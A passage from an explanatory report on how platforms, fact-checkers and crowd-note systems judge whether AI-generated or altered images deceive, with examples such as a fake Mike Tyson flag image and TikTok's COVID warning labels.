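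Such proof is harder for some writers to provide because not everyone keeps their drafts, and McLennan compares the demand for documents to a tax. These documents are also becoming weaker evidence, since a language model can produce outlines and rough drafts too. Writers who want to charge what Benn calls a human premium may accept the trouble of documenting their work, but people who fake the documents can charge it too.

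A "Human-made" label might still correct the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest it because Pennycook and colleagues found, in earlier fact-checking experiments, that adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. Readers could then see that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines.

### How people and platforms judge deception

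Fact-checkers look for evidence about the claim itself. One image in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment appears to show the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his fight on 15 November 2024. Checkers at the German news agency dpa compared it with verified photographs and found that in the image the tattoo on his face had the wrong shape, one on his chest was missing, and the sponsors' logos on the ropes were blurred or absent. Their article apparently came out three days after the fight.

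A published check like this gives reasons that readers can inspect, which no AI label does. But it takes work, and the picture spreads while somebody notices the post, finds reference material and writes up the answer. Platforms can apply one check to many copies with fingerprinting, which matches new uploads against a database of known pictures. Different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that people review the matches. Reviewers would also have to read the captions, because the Lahore photograph is not misleading in an article about the Lahore fire.

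Crowd notes divide the work of checking posts among users. X's Community Notes shows a note only when contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. That guards against one side taking over the system, but it can delay notes on divisive posts or keep them from appearing. Crowds do supply facts that posters leave out. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Chrysidis and colleagues studied five years of X posts with notes and found that 11% of the notes referred to AI generation, compared with only 1% of the posts' captions. The study covered only posts that had received a note, so it couldn't measure how many misleading posts never got one.

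Platforms can act faster and on a larger scale, but with more mistakes. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels for which researchers examined videos by hand. Of all the videos they examined, 37.3% were benign but had a warning and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none, so TikTok had handled about 45% of them wrongly.

That is what one would expect if a platform attached warnings to a topic instead of to particular claims. The study dates from the pandemic, and today's AI models could assess each video's claims much better than software did then. Research on Twitter found that the platform applied its warnings inconsistently across languages and formats, a further problem that better software might not fix. People who post in less common languages may get more wrong labels and have less chance of a competent appeal.

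Removal was also rare among the deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample. Two to four weeks after collecting the posts, the researchers found that one had disappeared from Instagram, three from TikTok, and none from X or YouTube. Uploaders may have taken down some of the missing posts themselves. Four deepfakes on X, all sexual, had an age restriction.

### Facts that are hard to find and judgements that come late

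Whether AI made a picture is a question of fact, and two people with all the evidence should give the same answer. If a mark recording the picture's origin survives and a platform reads it, the platform can establish that origin when the picture is posted. Whether the picture deceives usually can't be judged until people have started to share it, because its caption and audience can change.

The difference in reliability narrows when content carries no mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to judge by eye both whether a post was generated or altered and whether it met the legal definition of a deepfake. Before discussing their differences, pairs of trained coders reached only moderate to substantial agreement on the main questions, scoring between 0.59 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers found the boundary of a deepfake highly subjective even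 with the European Commission's detailed guidelines.

Deception is sometimes easier to establish than origin. Once Lead Stories matched the supposed 9/11 photograph to the Lahore fire, nobody had to debate what a reasonable viewer would think. Investigating the origin of the Commonwealth stories took a month, and the finding still didn't satisfy Granta. Montana's altered campaign flyers were harder to judge than the Lahore photograph because the dispute was about what they meant to voters.
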